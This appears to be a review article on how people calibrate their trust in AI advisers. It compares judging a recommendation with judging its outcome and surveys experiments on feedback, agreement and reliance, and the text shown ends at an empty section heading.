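# How people update their trust in AI advice: judging the recommendation or judging the result

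## How a decision with an AI adviser unfolds

People's trust in an AI system changes as they repeatedly take its advice. For example, a radiologist may read a series of X-rays with software that marks possible findings, or a student may work through a term's problem sets with a chatbot. Each recommendation gives the user some reason to raise or lower their trust in the next one. The user can work out whether the recommendation itself was right (process-based evaluation) or look at whether the task ended well (outcome-based evaluation). These evaluations often agree, but when they don't, a user who judges by the outcome may trust a good adviser less because of bad luck or a poor one more because of good luck.

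Research on the subject comes mainly from human factors (the study of how people work with machines), human-computer interaction and the psychology of decisions. Experimenters in these fields generally study a short decision that a person makes many times with the same adviser.

### The steps of one decision

Most of the experiments use some form of the judge-advisor system, which psychologists developed to study advice between people. The judge makes the decision, and the adviser can only recommend. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026), a study of people who receive advice from several AI systems, describes three stages: the person makes a first prediction, sees the AI's advice, and makes a final decision. Researchers who want to follow trust over time add feedback and a trust rating at the end.

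Yang, Schemanske and Searle (2021), in *Toward quantifying trust dynamics*, ran a simple version of the full sequence. Their 75 participants looked at 150 pictures for two seconds each and later took a memory test of 40 trials. Every trial paired a picture from the earlier set with a distractor, and went as follows:

1. The participant picked the picture they remembered and rated their confidence.
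2. An image-recognition aid suggested the left or the right picture.
3. The participant made a final choice, free to keep or change the first one.
4. The screen showed whether the final choice was correct.
5. The participant marked their trust in the aid on a line from no trust at all to complete trust, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100.

The aid was right on 70, 80 or 90 per cent of trials, depending on the group. Participants knew that it made mistakes but not how many. A trust update is the change in a participant's trust rating from one trial to the next, so 40 trials give 39 updates per person.

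The first answer shows what the person would have done alone. If the user and the AI both choose the left picture, and the user's final choice is also left, nobody can tell whether the user relied on the advice or ignored it. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) therefore infers reliance only from cases in which the first answer and the advice differ. If exactly one of them is right, there are four possible outcomes: the user switches from a wrong answer to right advice, keeps the wrong answer, switches from a right answer to wrong advice, or keeps the right answer.

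*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2026) used the same sequence of steps for 30 problems per person. Lay participants answered school science questions, and doctors made diagnoses. A simulated AI assistant gave a confidence figure with each recommendation. Afterwards, participants learned the correct answer and rated their trust from 0 to 10.

Some designs show the advice with the task, before the user has made a judgement. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found that users made their own judgement first in 20 and saw the advice with the task in four (a study could count under both). *Do People Engage Cognitively with AI?* (2022) showed the advice with the task in one condition because much decision-support software works that way.

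People respond differently to AI advice depending on whether they see it before or after making their own judgment. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of dogs. Some saw the AI's output from the start, while others had to enter a provisional diagnosis first. Those who diagnosed first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and rarely revised their diagnosis when the AI's output contradicted it. They also rated the advice as less useful. The sample is small, and earlier experiments with lay participants gave mixed results on whether the order matters. Still, experiments that ask for the user's answer first may understate how closely people follow advice they see from the start.

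### Trust, reliance and calibration

Trust is a user's belief that the AI adviser will help them with the task. This definition draws on *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), an influential review that defines trust as the attitude that an agent will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In the review's account, beliefs about a machine shape an attitude towards it, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. A single rating on a slider cannot separate belief from attitude, and most experiments are not designed to separate them.

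Reliance is what the user does with the advice: following it, changing an answer because of it, or rejecting it. In Lee and See's scheme, reliance is a behaviour that trust guides but does not fully determine. For example, an operator may trust an automatic controller but not have time to switch it on.

*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which students discussed five reasoning questions with a chatbot built on a large language model. For one group, the researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for the wrong answer on each of the first four questions, and the students saw the correct answer after every conversation. At the end, these students rated the chatbot's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, yet on the fifth question it had persuaded them to adopt its position 61 per cent of the time. They had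 little confidence in their own answer to that question, which probably accounts for part of the result, since a person with no firm view may go along with an adviser they think poorly of.

Students interviewed for *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) said they had little trust in AI, citing invented facts and weak mathematics, but they relied on it heavily, partly because social barriers made human experts harder to approach. *How do we assess the trustworthiness of AI?* (Schlicker, Baum and colleagues, 2025) notes that people who trust a system may still do the job themselves when a mistake would have serious consequences, and that people who have little trust in it may act as if they trust it when they are short of time. Researchers therefore can't infer how much people trust a system only from how often they follow its advice.

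Calibration is the match between a user's trust and the adviser's actual accuracy. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a system's capabilities overtrust. Their example is the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours without the crew intervening, then ran aground. They call trust that falls short of a system's capabilities distrust, and cite paper-mill operators who rejected automated controllers and so lost much of the controllers' benefit.

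A user over-relies on a single recommendation by following it when it is wrong, and under-relies by rejecting it when it is right. Srinivasan and Thomason measure both as rates, counting only problems where the user's first answer differed from the AI's. The over-reliance rate is the share of wrong recommendations that the user switched to, and the under-reliance rate is the share of right ones that the user did not adopt.

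A user whose trust is well calibrated can still make either error. Suppose an adviser is right 80 per cent of the time and the user believes exactly that. If the user follows every recommendation, they will be wrong one time in five, even though their trust is perfectly calibrated. To do better, they would have to tell which recommendations are right case by case. Raees and Papangelis likewise say that simply complying with an accurate system does not count as appropriate reliance.

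### Two kinds of feedback

What a user can learn from a decision depends on what they find out afterwards. Correctness feedback is information about whether the AI's recommendation was right. Outcome feedback is information about how the user's final decision turned out.

Experiments often let participants learn both whether their own decision was correct and whether the AI's advice was. Srinivasan and Thomason told participants both. Yang and colleagues reported only whether the participant's final choice was correct, but because there were only two pictures to choose from, participants could work out whether the aid had been right, which few real tasks allow. For example, a participant who chose left against the aid's advice and saw that left was correct knew that the aid had been wrong.

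The terms also vary between authors. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, use "outcome feedback" for showing people the correct response after each case. That response lets people check the AI directly, so it serves as correctness feedback. Berger and colleagues reviewed 74 studies that compared people, AI systems and the two together, and found that only ten included conditions with such feedback. An earlier survey they cite found it in six of 124 studies. Much of the published research on AI advice therefore describes people who never learned whether the advice was correct.

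Outside the laboratory, people often cannot judge AI advice by its result. Jones and colleagues list several reasons. Feedback on financial, dietary or career advice may arrive late, when the user can no longer connect it with a particular recommendation. A rejected job application has many possible causes besides the chatbot that helped write it. Some historical or personal questions never get a decisive answer.

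Jones and colleagues also ran their experiment without feedback. On the fifth question, the chatbot that had been wrong four times persuaded students 89 per cent of the time, and the chatbot that had been right four times persuaded them 90 per cent of the time. The students' ratings reflected some of the difference in how often the two had been wrong, but the students relied on both about equally. They had only five short conversations, and longer use might teach people more.

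### A doctor, a scan and four cases

For example, a doctor sees a patient who has had headaches for several weeks. The doctor forms a first view, and then an AI system advises that a scan is unnecessary. The doctor decides whether to order one anyway. Later, the doctor may learn how the patient is doing, or the patient may never come back.

Yang and colleagues open their paper with a hypothetical case. Two medically identical patients find blood in their stools, and a decision system rates both as very low risk, with no need for a colonoscopy. One insists on having the colonoscopy anyway. It reveals cancerous polyps, and removing them saves his life. The other cannot easily afford the examination, goes without it, and is soon diagnosed with colon cancer. Yang and colleagues ask whether trust in the system would fall by the same amount in both cases, given that it made the same mistake in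 each.

In the scan example, advice is right if it was sound given the information available when the doctor had to decide. The result is what happened to the patient. Right or wrong advice can be followed by a good or bad result, so such cases fall into four groups.

| | Good result | Bad result |
|---|---|---|
| **Right advice** (nothing in the symptoms or history called for a scan) | The doctor orders no scan, and the headaches pass. | The doctor orders no scan, and the patient turns out to have a rare tumour that no sign had pointed to. |
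| **Wrong advice** (the history contained a warning sign that called for a scan) | The doctor orders no scan, and the patient happens to be healthy. Or the doctor overrules the AI, and the scan catches a tumour early. | The doctor orders no scan, and a tumour grows for months before anyone finds it. |

When right advice is followed by a good result, or wrong advice by a bad one, trust should move the same way whether the doctor judges the AI by its recommendation or by the result. The two evaluations differ in the mixed cases. After the rare tumour, a doctor who reviews the notes will find nothing wrong with the recommendation, while a doctor who goes by the result will trust the system less. After the lucky escape, a doctor who reviews the notes will find that the recommendation was wrong, while one who goes by the result will trust the system more. This second case is easier to miss because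 doctors have little reason to review a healthy patient's file.

The mixed cases in the table can arise in two ways. The first is chance, since a sound decision can end badly and a careless one can end well. The second is the user's own choice, as when the doctor overrules wrong advice and saves the patient. Only the second is possible in the memory test of Yang and colleagues, because each pair of pictures has a definite answer and luck plays no part once the participant has chosen. Participants can get a bad result despite right advice by sticking to a mistaken memory, or a good result despite wrong advice by rightly ignoring it. These results reflect the user's judgment as well as the adviser's, so they are not quite the same test as a patient's bad luck.

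### How small updates add up

Trust usually changes only slightly after a single recommendation. On the 100-point scale used by Yang and colleagues, a correct recommendation raised trust by 1.2 to 1.9 points on average, depending on the participant's answers before and after seeing it. A wrong one lowered trust by 3.7 to 5.0 points, about as much as two to four correct recommendations raised it.

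Over 40 trials, these small updates added up to large differences between the groups. Final trust averaged 56.6 with the aid that was right 70 per cent of the time, 73.8 at 80 per cent and 81.6 at 90 per cent. The aid's overall reliability had no detectable effect on the size of individual updates, and Yang and colleagues conclude that the gap accumulated because participants with a less reliable aid experienced more of the large drops. Gains roughly cancel losses at three errors in every ten trials and far outweigh them at one in ten.

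Users carry their accumulated trust into the next decision. Srinivasan and Thomason grouped participants' decisions by their trust rating from the previous problem and compared how often people switched to the AI's answer when it differed from their own. Across the three settings they tested, the correlation between trust and switching ranged from about 0.80 to 0.95. Doctors accepted 26 per cent of the AI's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8 per cent when it was lower. These figures pool decisions from many people, so the pattern may partly reflect stable differences in how trusting people are, as well as changes in each person's trust.

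## Two ways of judging a recommendation

In the usual account, process-based evaluation is analytic, because the user makes the effort to compare the recommendation with the evidence. Outcome-based evaluation is considered heuristic, because the user relies on a simple rule instead. In the scan example, if the patient recovers, the doctor concludes that the advice was good.

If this account is right, busy or tired people would be more likely to judge advice by its results, and luck would influence their trust more. The account draws on older research into reasoning, persuasion, trust in machines and the quality of decisions. Some of that research supports it better than the rest.

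### Where the idea comes from

Dual-process theories divide reasoning into two types. Type 1 is fast and automatic and usually supplies a default answer. Type 2 depends on working memory, where people hold information while they use it. People use Type 2 more fully when a problem needs deliberate judgement. *Responsible use of generative AI in Chinese vocational education* (2026) applies this distinction to learners who use AI to find information. On this view, fast and fluent answers encourage a general trust in the AI and make learners less likely to check what it tells them.

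Social psychologists developed a similar distinction to explain how messages change people's minds. In Shelly Chaiken's heuristic-systematic model, people either examine the content of a message (systematic processing) or go by an easily noticed cue, such as the speaker's credentials (heuristic processing). Richard Petty and John Cacioppo's elaboration likelihood model makes much the same distinction between a central route and a peripheral route. Chaiken and Ledgerwood (2015) explain that people process a message systematically only if they are able and motivated to. Using a cue takes much less mental work and requires little time or knowledge.

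Chaiken (1980), in *Heuristic Versus Systematic Information Processing*, had participants read a message containing either two or six arguments from a likable or unlikable communicator. Participants who had a reason to think about the topic, because they expected to discuss it at a later session, changed their opinions more after six arguments than after two, and the communicator's likability made no difference. In a later experiment, *Heuristic processing can bias systematic processing* (1994), participants who thought the task unimportant relied entirely on the source's credibility, whether the arguments were strong or weak.

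The two modes can also operate together. When the task was important but the message was ambiguous, both the message's content and the credibility of its source affected people's attitudes. Credibility had this effect partly by changing how people processed the content. If the same happens with AI advice, users' existing trust in an adviser may make them more lenient when they check its unclear recommendations.

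In *Persuasion by a Single Route*, Kruglanski and Thompson (1999) summarise another prediction of both models, that opinions based on careful processing last longer, predict behaviour better and are harder to change. By analogy, trust a user builds by checking recommendations should survive a single bad result better than trust built on a run of good results. This is an extrapolation, because the models concern opinions about a message's topic rather than trust in its source.

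Calling a task's result a heuristic cue is also an extrapolation. The cues in the persuasion experiments, such as likability, were available while people read the message and had no necessary connection with whether it was true. A patient's recovery comes later and may depend on whether the advice was good, so it's at least some evidence about the advice. In *From Competence to Calibration*, Malik, ul Haq and Shahid (2025) apply Chaiken's model to AI, but they treat results as feedback that changes what the user expects next time, separate from heuristic processing. Their examples of heuristic processing are trusting a system because it looks professional, answers immediately or sounds confident. Their model is conceptual, and they have not tested it.

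Lee and See's account of trust in automation has three routes instead of two:

- **Analytic:** the user estimates from experience how likely the system is to help, and weighs the costs and benefits of relying on it.
- **Analogical:** the user judges the system by its category, its reputation or a rule. For example, people respond more slowly to an alarm that has given false warnings, but in one experiment gossip that false alarms were rarer than they really were counteracted this.
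- **Affective:** the user reacts emotionally when the system meets or violates their expectations. Lee and See think that feelings influence analysis more than analysis influences feelings.

A bad result could affect trust by any of these routes. It might alarm the doctor, or it might add one more case to a running estimate of how often the AI fails. Lee and See put such estimates under the analytic route, whereas the usual account treats learning from results as non-analytic. They add that experts seldom make these calculations consciously, so a purely analytic account probably overstates how much people calculate.

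### Sound, correct and successful

Decision researchers have long separated the quality of a decision from its result. People show outcome bias when they rate the same decision as worse because it ended badly. The person who made the decision could not have known the result, so it should not count against them. Baron and Hershey described this bias in 1988, and Yang and colleagues class it among the heuristics and biases that affect trust.

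Yang and colleagues also describe hindsight bias, the tendency to think, once an event has happened, that it was more likely all along. This can affect users who try to judge only the recommendation. A doctor who rereads the notes after a tumour has been found may see a warning in a detail that would have meant nothing at the time.

The word "right" can mean three things here. Advice is sound if the evidence available at the time supported it. It is correct if it matches the facts, so "no scan is necessary" is correct if there was no tumour for a scan to find. The task is successful if it ends well for the patient.

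Sound advice can be incorrect. Suppose that one in a thousand patients with ordinary headaches and a clean history has a tumour, and the doctor cannot tell from the notes which one. Advising all of them against a scan may be sound, because scans cost money and lead to needless follow-up, but the advice is incorrect for the patient with the tumour.

The doctor's own decision can then separate a correct recommendation from a successful result, as some of these cases show:

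| What happens after the AI advises against a scan | Sound? | Correct? | Successful? |
|---|---|---|---|
| There were no warning signs. The doctor orders no scan, and the headaches pass. | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| There were no warning signs. The doctor orders no scan, and a rare tumour grows unnoticed. | Yes | No | No |
| There were no warning signs. The doctor orders a scan anyway and catches the rare tumour early. | Yes | No | Yes |
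| The AI missed a warning sign. The doctor orders no scan, and the patient is healthy. | No | Yes | Yes |
| There were no warning signs. The doctor orders a scan anyway, and a harmless finding leads to a needless operation with complications. | Yes | Yes | No |

A user who judges the recommendation may judge its soundness or its correctness, depending on what they can find out. The doctor can tell from the notes alone whether the advice was sound, but needs something more, such as a later test or an expert's review, to learn whether it was correct. In another hypothetical case from Yang and colleagues, a doctor and a decision system disagree about whether a patient's skin lesion is cancer, and an expert review confirms that the system is correct before anyone knows how the patient will fare.

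In laboratory tasks, feedback usually tells participants whether the advice was correct, so they rarely have to consider whether it was sound. The two judgments can still differ. Jones and colleagues describe a case from one of their experiments in which a human adviser used mistaken reasoning to persuade a participant of the correct answer. Someone who spotted the mistake would have had reason to trust this adviser less, even though the correct answer alone would have been a reason to trust them more.

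### What "process" refers to

Lee and See use the word "process" in another sense. They divide the information people use to judge a machine into three kinds: performance (what it does and how reliably), process (how it works) and purpose (why its designers built it). Process information about the scan adviser might include which symptoms it uses and how it weighs them.

A doctor can do a process-based evaluation without any of this information, just by comparing the recommendation with the patient's notes. If the doctor finds that the AI has been right about 19 of the last 20 patients, Lee and See would call that performance information. A doctor who learns that the developers trained the system only on adults has process information, and may trust it less with children before checking any of its recommendations.

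"Process" could also mean the reasons an adviser gives, which people can judge separately from its conclusion. In *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons*, Park, Varadarajan and colleagues (2026) gave 121 participants a questionnaire about their values, then showed them eight everyday dilemmas, such as whether to take a promotion or keep more time for one's children. Three AI advisers responded to each dilemma. One recommended the option that fit the participant's values and gave reasons based on those values. Another recommended the same option for different reasons, and the third appealed to the participant's values but recommended the opposite option.

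When participants chose which adviser to ask, they picked the third 40 per cent of the time, more often than either of the others. They cared more about the recommended option when they considered using the advisers for new tasks. They chose to have no adviser 38 per cent of the time when it would act on their behalf, compared with 12 per cent when they would only consult it.

The experiment shows that people may prefer an adviser whose reasons they share even when they don't expect to agree with its recommendation. A trust rating alone can't show whether a user had the reasons or the recommendation in mind. The experiment doesn't show whether people can recognise good advice, because the dilemmas had no correct answers and participants never saw any outcomes.

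### Do the two kinds of evaluation differ in effort?

Judging a recommendation can also be a shortcut. A doctor who thinks a scan is unnecessary may trust the AI more when it recommends the same thing, without looking at the notes again. The doctor has judged the recommendation rather than the result, but only by checking whether it matches their own view. If both have made the same mistake, the doctor gains trust in the AI from an error that should have reduced it.

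How well this shortcut works depends on the user's own judgement. Jones and colleagues cite experiments in which people learned to tell good human advisers from bad ones without feedback, for instance when the adviser's guesses were much less accurate than their own. Students had little chance to do this with the questions Jones and colleagues used. A separate group of 90 students who tried the questions scored 47 per cent on average, about what they would have scored by guessing between the two possible answers. Agreement with a student's first answer was therefore very weak evidence that the chatbot was right.

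Discussing the questions did not make up for this. Across the four experiments, arguing for the truth gave an adviser an advantage only when participants were already very confident in their own answer. Students came to rely more on accurate chatbots than on inaccurate ones only when they received feedback.

The feedback showed the correct answer, so students could check the chatbot's recommendation just by comparing the two. In one experiment, Jones and colleagues replaced some of the conversations with a one-line hint that gave only the chatbot's answer. A good track record did not increase the persuasiveness of the conversations significantly more than that of the hints. The researchers suggest that people may have learned how often the chatbot was right and used that as a cue. If so, people can learn accurately from feedback without thinking much about the advice itself.

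Learning from results can take a lot of thought. A hospital might compare several hundred patients whose doctors followed the AI with similar patients whose doctors overruled it, adjusting for how ill each group was at the start. This is outcome-based evaluation, but it takes far more work than reading one patient's notes. Even a doctor working alone can keep a tally and discount results that were largely due to luck.

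Kruglanski and Thompson question the division on more general grounds. They argue that cues and arguments are both evidence, and that people reason from them in the same way. In their example, an environmental specialist, Dr Smith, calls for a ban on freon because it destroys the ozone layer. One listener reasons that anything that damages the ozone layer should be banned, and freon damages it, so freon should be banned. Another reasons that experts are right, and Dr Smith is an expert, so Dr Smith is right about freon. Both listeners apply a general rule to a particular fact, though psychologists would traditionally call the first listener's reasoning systematic and the second's heuristic.

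The same applies to AI advice. "Patients with this warning sign need a scan, and this patient has it" has the same form as "good advice leads to recovery, and this patient recovered". Kruglanski and Thompson think that effort depends on how long, complex or unclear the evidence is, and either kind of evidence can be simple or difficult. They also point out that Petty and Cacioppo allow for fairly complex reasoning on the peripheral route, as long as people don't examine the arguments in the message. Outcome-based evaluation is heuristic in this narrower sense because the user doesn't examine the advice, but it isn't necessarily easy.

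These examples are exceptions to the pairing, but it may still describe what people typically do. Outside the laboratory, checking a recommendation usually requires holding several facts in mind and comparing them, while a result is often a single plain fact. If the pairing does typically hold, a second task that occupies working memory should weaken process-based evaluation and leave outcome-based evaluation mostly intact. *How Cognitive Load Affects Dynamic Trust Calibration in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) reports a study of whether load has this selective effect.

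Existing evidence on load and trust supports the pairing only indirectly. *How AI-Generated Content Shapes User Trust* (2026) found that higher cognitive load was associated with less systematic and more heuristic processing. These findings are correlational, and the participants were judging AI-generated videos, not advice. Systematic processing was also associated with higher trust, and heuristic processing with slightly lower trust, so people who think less about AI content don't necessarily trust it more.

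Even a clear effect of load would not resolve Kruglanski and Thompson's objection. They would expect load to interfere with whichever evaluation uses the more complicated evidence. If an experiment pairs a difficult check with a simple message that the task succeeded, both theories predict that load will impair the check more. To distinguish the theories, researchers would also need to test easy checks and complicated results.

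### Judging the advice and judging the adviser

Trust is a belief about the adviser, so checking a recommendation affects trust only if the user credits or blames the adviser. In *Dissociated Responses to AI*, Aydin and Malle (2024) found that advice can persuade people without making them think better of the adviser. In their first study, 196 participants read two difficult legal cases, one about parole and one about an insanity plea. They rated which decision they favoured on a 100-point scale, then rated again after reading an argument from a "legal advisor" or an "AI legal advisor". They also rated how much they approved of the adviser giving that advice.

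Aydin and Malle found that the arguments shifted opinions by about 5 to 9 points, with no significant difference between the AI and the human. Approval was lower for the AI, at 54 against 62 in the parole case and 49 against 59 in the insanity case, although the difference in the parole case fell just short of statistical significance. They detected no relationship between how far people changed their minds and how much they approved of the adviser.

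In the second study, 211 participants read one case and heard opposing arguments from a human and an AI. The two were again about equally persuasive, and the AI again received less approval. Participants also rated their trust in each adviser from 0 to 5. They considered the AI almost as competent and reliable as the human (3.1 against 3.5) but gave it much lower ratings for moral qualities such as sincerity and integrity (2.5 against 3.5). Neither kind of trust was related to how much the arguments had persuaded them.

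Aydin and Malle suggest that people process the content of advice and evaluate its source through something like the central and peripheral routes, respectively. Their results fit this explanation but do not establish it, because they did not measure effort or give participants a second task. All the arguments were well made, the participants had nothing at stake, and nobody learned whether the advice was good. The lower approval was a reaction to the label "AI", so it can't be treated as a judgment of the outcome either.

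Jones and colleagues, by contrast, found that chatbots were more persuasive than human advisers (83 versus 65 per cent). The results may differ because Aydin and Malle gave the human and the AI the same arguments, while the chatbots and people in Jones and colleagues' experiment each made their own. A record of good advice also increased reliance on the chatbots more than on the human advisers, even though participants saw the correct answer after every conversation with either.

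## Checking whether the recommendation is right

A user can judge a recommendation before any feedback arrives. In the scan example, the doctor can decide independently whether the patient needs a scan, then compare that decision with the AI's advice. The surer the doctor is, the more a mismatch should count against the AI. The doctor can also look for signs that the advice is implausible, such as when it doesn't account for an earlier cancer in the patient's notes. Spotting these signs takes less knowledge than making the whole diagnosis, and an explanation may help by listing the facts the AI used.

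All of these checks depend on what the user already knows, but people often ask for advice because they don't know the answer. He, Bharos and Gadiraju note in *Debugging as an Intervention to Facilitate Appropriate Reliance on AI Systems* that it is hard to judge whether a single piece of AI advice is trustworthy, especially without feedback on the system's performance.

### Clinicians who rated advice before feedback

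*Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* (Choudhury, Shahsavar and Gurses, 2026) reports a pilot study with 59 nurses and nine physicians from an online panel. Each participant read 21 short fictional cases about common adult complaints, each with an AI's diagnosis and recommendation. The researchers deliberately made the AI's output wrong in 11 cases. They used a chatbot to draft the material from a medical textbook, and a physician reviewed it.

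For each case, participants accepted or rejected the recommendation. They then rated from 1 to 7 how much they trusted it, how transparent they found it and how likely they were to act on it. The trust score was the average of the three ratings. Participants learned whether the recommendation was correct only after submitting these answers. They gained ten points for accepting correct advice or rejecting wrong advice, and lost ten otherwise.

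Participants rated their trust 0.77 points lower for wrong recommendations than for correct ones (95 per cent confidence interval 0.51 to 1.04), or about 0.42 standard deviations. They gave each rating before receiving feedback on that case, so they must have been reacting to the case or the advice itself. The first four recommendations in each series were correct, and participants had seen feedback confirming this. The fifth was wrong, and in one series average trust fell from 5.38 on the fourth case to 3.56 on the fifth, before any feedback had shown that the AI could make a mistake.

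Even so, participants accepted half of the wrong recommendations (374 of 748). They rejected about 16 per cent of the correct ones. Overall, they made the appropriate choice 66 per cent of the time, compared with 48 per cent if they had accepted everything and 52 per cent if they had rejected everything, so their checks were useful. Choudhury and colleagues suggest that people may accept wrong advice because it looks plausible, saves effort or is hard to verify. We can't tell from the averages whether individual participants recognised an error and accepted the advice anyway.

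The researchers randomly assigned participants to one of two series of cases, with 34 people in each. Trust was lower for wrong advice in both series, but it changed differently over time:

| | Series A | Series B |
|---|---|---|
| Time limit per case | None | 45 seconds |
| Participants with over ten years' experience | 38% | 74% |
| Difference in trust between wrong and correct advice | −0.85 | −0.68 |
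| Change in trust from one case to the next | −0.056 | +0.004 (no detectable trend) |
| Wrong recommendations accepted | 49% | 51% |

In series A, the downward trend is about 1.1 points between the first case and the last. Series B had the same number of wrong recommendations but no such decline. The series also differed in their cases and, after the eighth case, in the order of right and wrong advice, so it is unclear which difference mattered. The time limit also complicates the figures for rejected advice, because the researchers counted as rejections 50 decisions that participants in series B had not recorded. Leaving these out changes the overall results only slightly, to 52 per cent of wrong advice accepted and 13 per cent of correct advice rejected.

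The choice of cases may also explain part of the trust difference. Everyone who saw a given case got the same recommendation, so the cases with wrong advice may themselves have been harder or more confusing. Participants rated their trust 0.47 points lower for advice on cases they found more difficult. Also, most participants were nurses, who don't ordinarily make all the diagnoses in primary care.

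If checking depends on knowledge, experts should be better than novices at telling right advice from wrong, and everyone should be better at it on easy cases. An exploratory analysis found both patterns. The trust difference was 0.70 points larger among participants with more than ten years' experience and 0.33 points smaller on difficult cases. Choudhury and colleagues treat these results only as hypotheses for further research because the sample was small.

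### The same result with and without a mistake

People who can't check advice themselves may still see someone else find a mistake in it. In *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026) had 157 participants play a student planning a semester's courses with a human adviser. The participants followed the conversation through screenshots and couldn't check the courses independently.

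In some versions, the student chose an invalid course and the adviser didn't notice at first. The adviser then found the problem by checking a rule book, asked an AI assistant to check the schedule, or received an automatic warning from the AI. In the other versions, the student's choices were valid. Every version ended with a correct schedule.

Participants had less trust in an adviser who had missed the invalid course. In the versions without AI, they rated the adviser's trustworthiness at 63.9 out of 100 on average after a mistake and 84.6 without one. Their willingness to use the adviser again averaged 4.4 out of 7 after a mistake and 6.4 without one. The mistake affected ratings of the adviser's expertise more than ratings of integrity or benevolence, as expected if participants were judging competence.

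The schedule was correct every time, so participants must have based these judgements on the adviser's performance, not on whether the task had succeeded. But they only had to watch a correction, which is much easier than finding an error unaided. The correction also made the conversation less smooth, and some participants may have counted that as a slightly worse result. Each person saw only one version, so the experiment compares trust between groups and doesn't track how one person's trust changes.

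Participants mainly penalized the human adviser for the mistake. Their trust in the AI assistant did not differ significantly between the versions with and without a mistake, even though the AI had found the mistake. On two of three measures, they rated the adviser and AI as a team lower after a mistake. Whether the adviser called on the AI or the AI intervened automatically made no significant difference to any of the ratings.

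Kim and colleagues suggest that participants held the human responsible for the advice, although they did not measure responsibility directly. Participants also had little basis for judging the AI, because it was always right when it intervened and didn't indicate how certain it was. So although the experiment shows that people can judge an adviser's performance separately from the result, it doesn't show how much trust an AI would lose for the same mistake.

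### Agreement as a substitute for correctness

Most users have no rule book or second adviser to expose an AI's mistakes, but they can notice whether its answer matches their own. *Shaping Human-AI Collaboration in Education* (Wang, Ni and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which trust closely followed such matches. Fifty-nine trainee teachers predicted the final grades of 25 school students from information such as earlier grades, absences and weekly study time. A machine-learning model also predicted each student's grade. The trainees rated their trust in the AI after every prediction but never learned the actual grades.

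Trust averaged about 6.0 out of 7 when the trainee and the AI agreed and about 4.3 when they disagreed. Wang and colleagues point out that the lower figure is still above the midpoint of the scale, so disagreement reduced trust but did not eliminate it.

The researchers observed whether trainees agreed with the AI rather than assigning agreement, so the direction of cause and effect is uncertain. About half the trainees saw the AI's prediction before making their own, and they may have disagreed with predictions they already distrusted. In that case, low trust would have caused the disagreement.

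Lu and Yin (2021), in *Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited*, avoided this problem by controlling how often the AI agreed with people. Their 301 online participants predicted whether someone at a speed-dating event wanted to see their date again. They answered before and after seeing the AI's prediction, and received no feedback on any of the 30 tasks.

For the first phase, Lu and Yin used 20 tasks on which other participants in a pilot study had been confident and had mostly given the same answer. They set the AI's predictions to match the majority answer on 40, 70 or 100 per cent of the tasks, depending on the group, while keeping its accuracy at 70 per cent for everyone. The second phase had ten tasks on which people tended to be unsure, and all three groups saw the same AI predictions. Any difference between the groups in this phase must therefore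 have come from the agreement they had experienced in the first phase.

When their first answer differed from the AI's, participants whose AI had agreed with them more often switched to its answer more than the low-agreement group did, by about half a standard deviation. Greater agreement also led people to follow the AI more on tasks where it was wrong. Participants considered the AI that agreed with them to be more accurate, competent and reliable, though it was no more accurate than the others.

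### How much agreement reveals about accuracy

Agreement can be real evidence of accuracy, and simple arithmetic shows how strong this evidence is. Suppose each case has two possible answers. The user is right with probability *h*, the AI is right with probability *a*, and their errors are independent, so the user's being wrong on a case makes the AI neither more nor less likely to be wrong on it. The two agree if both are right, which has probability *ha*, or if both are wrong, which has probability (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*). In total:

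agreement = *ha* + (1 − *h*)(1 − *a*)

In *The role of decision confidence in advice-taking and trust formation*, Pescetelli and Yeung (2020) use this formula to show what people could learn about an adviser from agreement alone. If a user is right 70 per cent of the time, an AI that is right 60 per cent of the time will agree with them in 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 54 per cent of cases. An AI that is right 90 per cent of the time will agree in 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 66 per cent. The second AI is right 30 percentage points more often but agrees with the user only 12 points more often.

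The difference depends on the user's own accuracy:

| User's accuracy | Agreement with an AI that is right 60% of the time | Agreement with an AI that is right 90% of the time | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0 points |
| 70% | 54% | 66% | 12 points |
| 90% | 58% | 82% | 24 points |
| 100% | 60% | 90% | 30 points |

In general, when the AI's accuracy rises, its rate of agreement with the user rises by 2*h* − 1 times as much, where *h* is the user's own chance of being right. A user who does no better than guessing (*h* = 0.5) will agree with any AI half the time, so they can't use agreement to judge how accurate it is. If the user is usually wrong, a more accurate AI agrees with them less often.

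These differences are hard to notice. Over 20 patients, a doctor who is right 70 per cent of the time can expect to agree with the weaker AI about 11 times and with the better one about 13 times. Chance could easily hide a difference this small. If the same doctor were told whether each recommendation was right, they could expect to see 12 right recommendations from the weaker AI and 18 from the better one.

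Pescetelli and Yeung also point out that people who treat the agreement rate as the adviser's accuracy will underestimate a good adviser unless they are always right themselves. The doctor in this example would agree with the better AI on 66 per cent of patients and might conclude that it was slightly less accurate than they were, although it was right 90 per cent of the time. A doctor who knew their own accuracy could correct for this by solving the formula for *a*, which gives (0.66 − 0.3) ÷ 0.4 = 0.9, but few people are likely to do so.

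Agreement is more informative when there are more than two possible answers, because a user and an AI that are both wrong will often choose different wrong answers. With five options, and errors spread evenly over the four wrong ones, a user with 70 per cent accuracy would agree with the weaker AI on 45 per cent of cases and with the better one on about 64 per cent. That is a difference of about 19 points, compared with 12 when there are only two options. A diagnosis with many plausible candidates may therefore be a better test than a yes-or-no decision about a scan.

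### Giving more weight to confident answers

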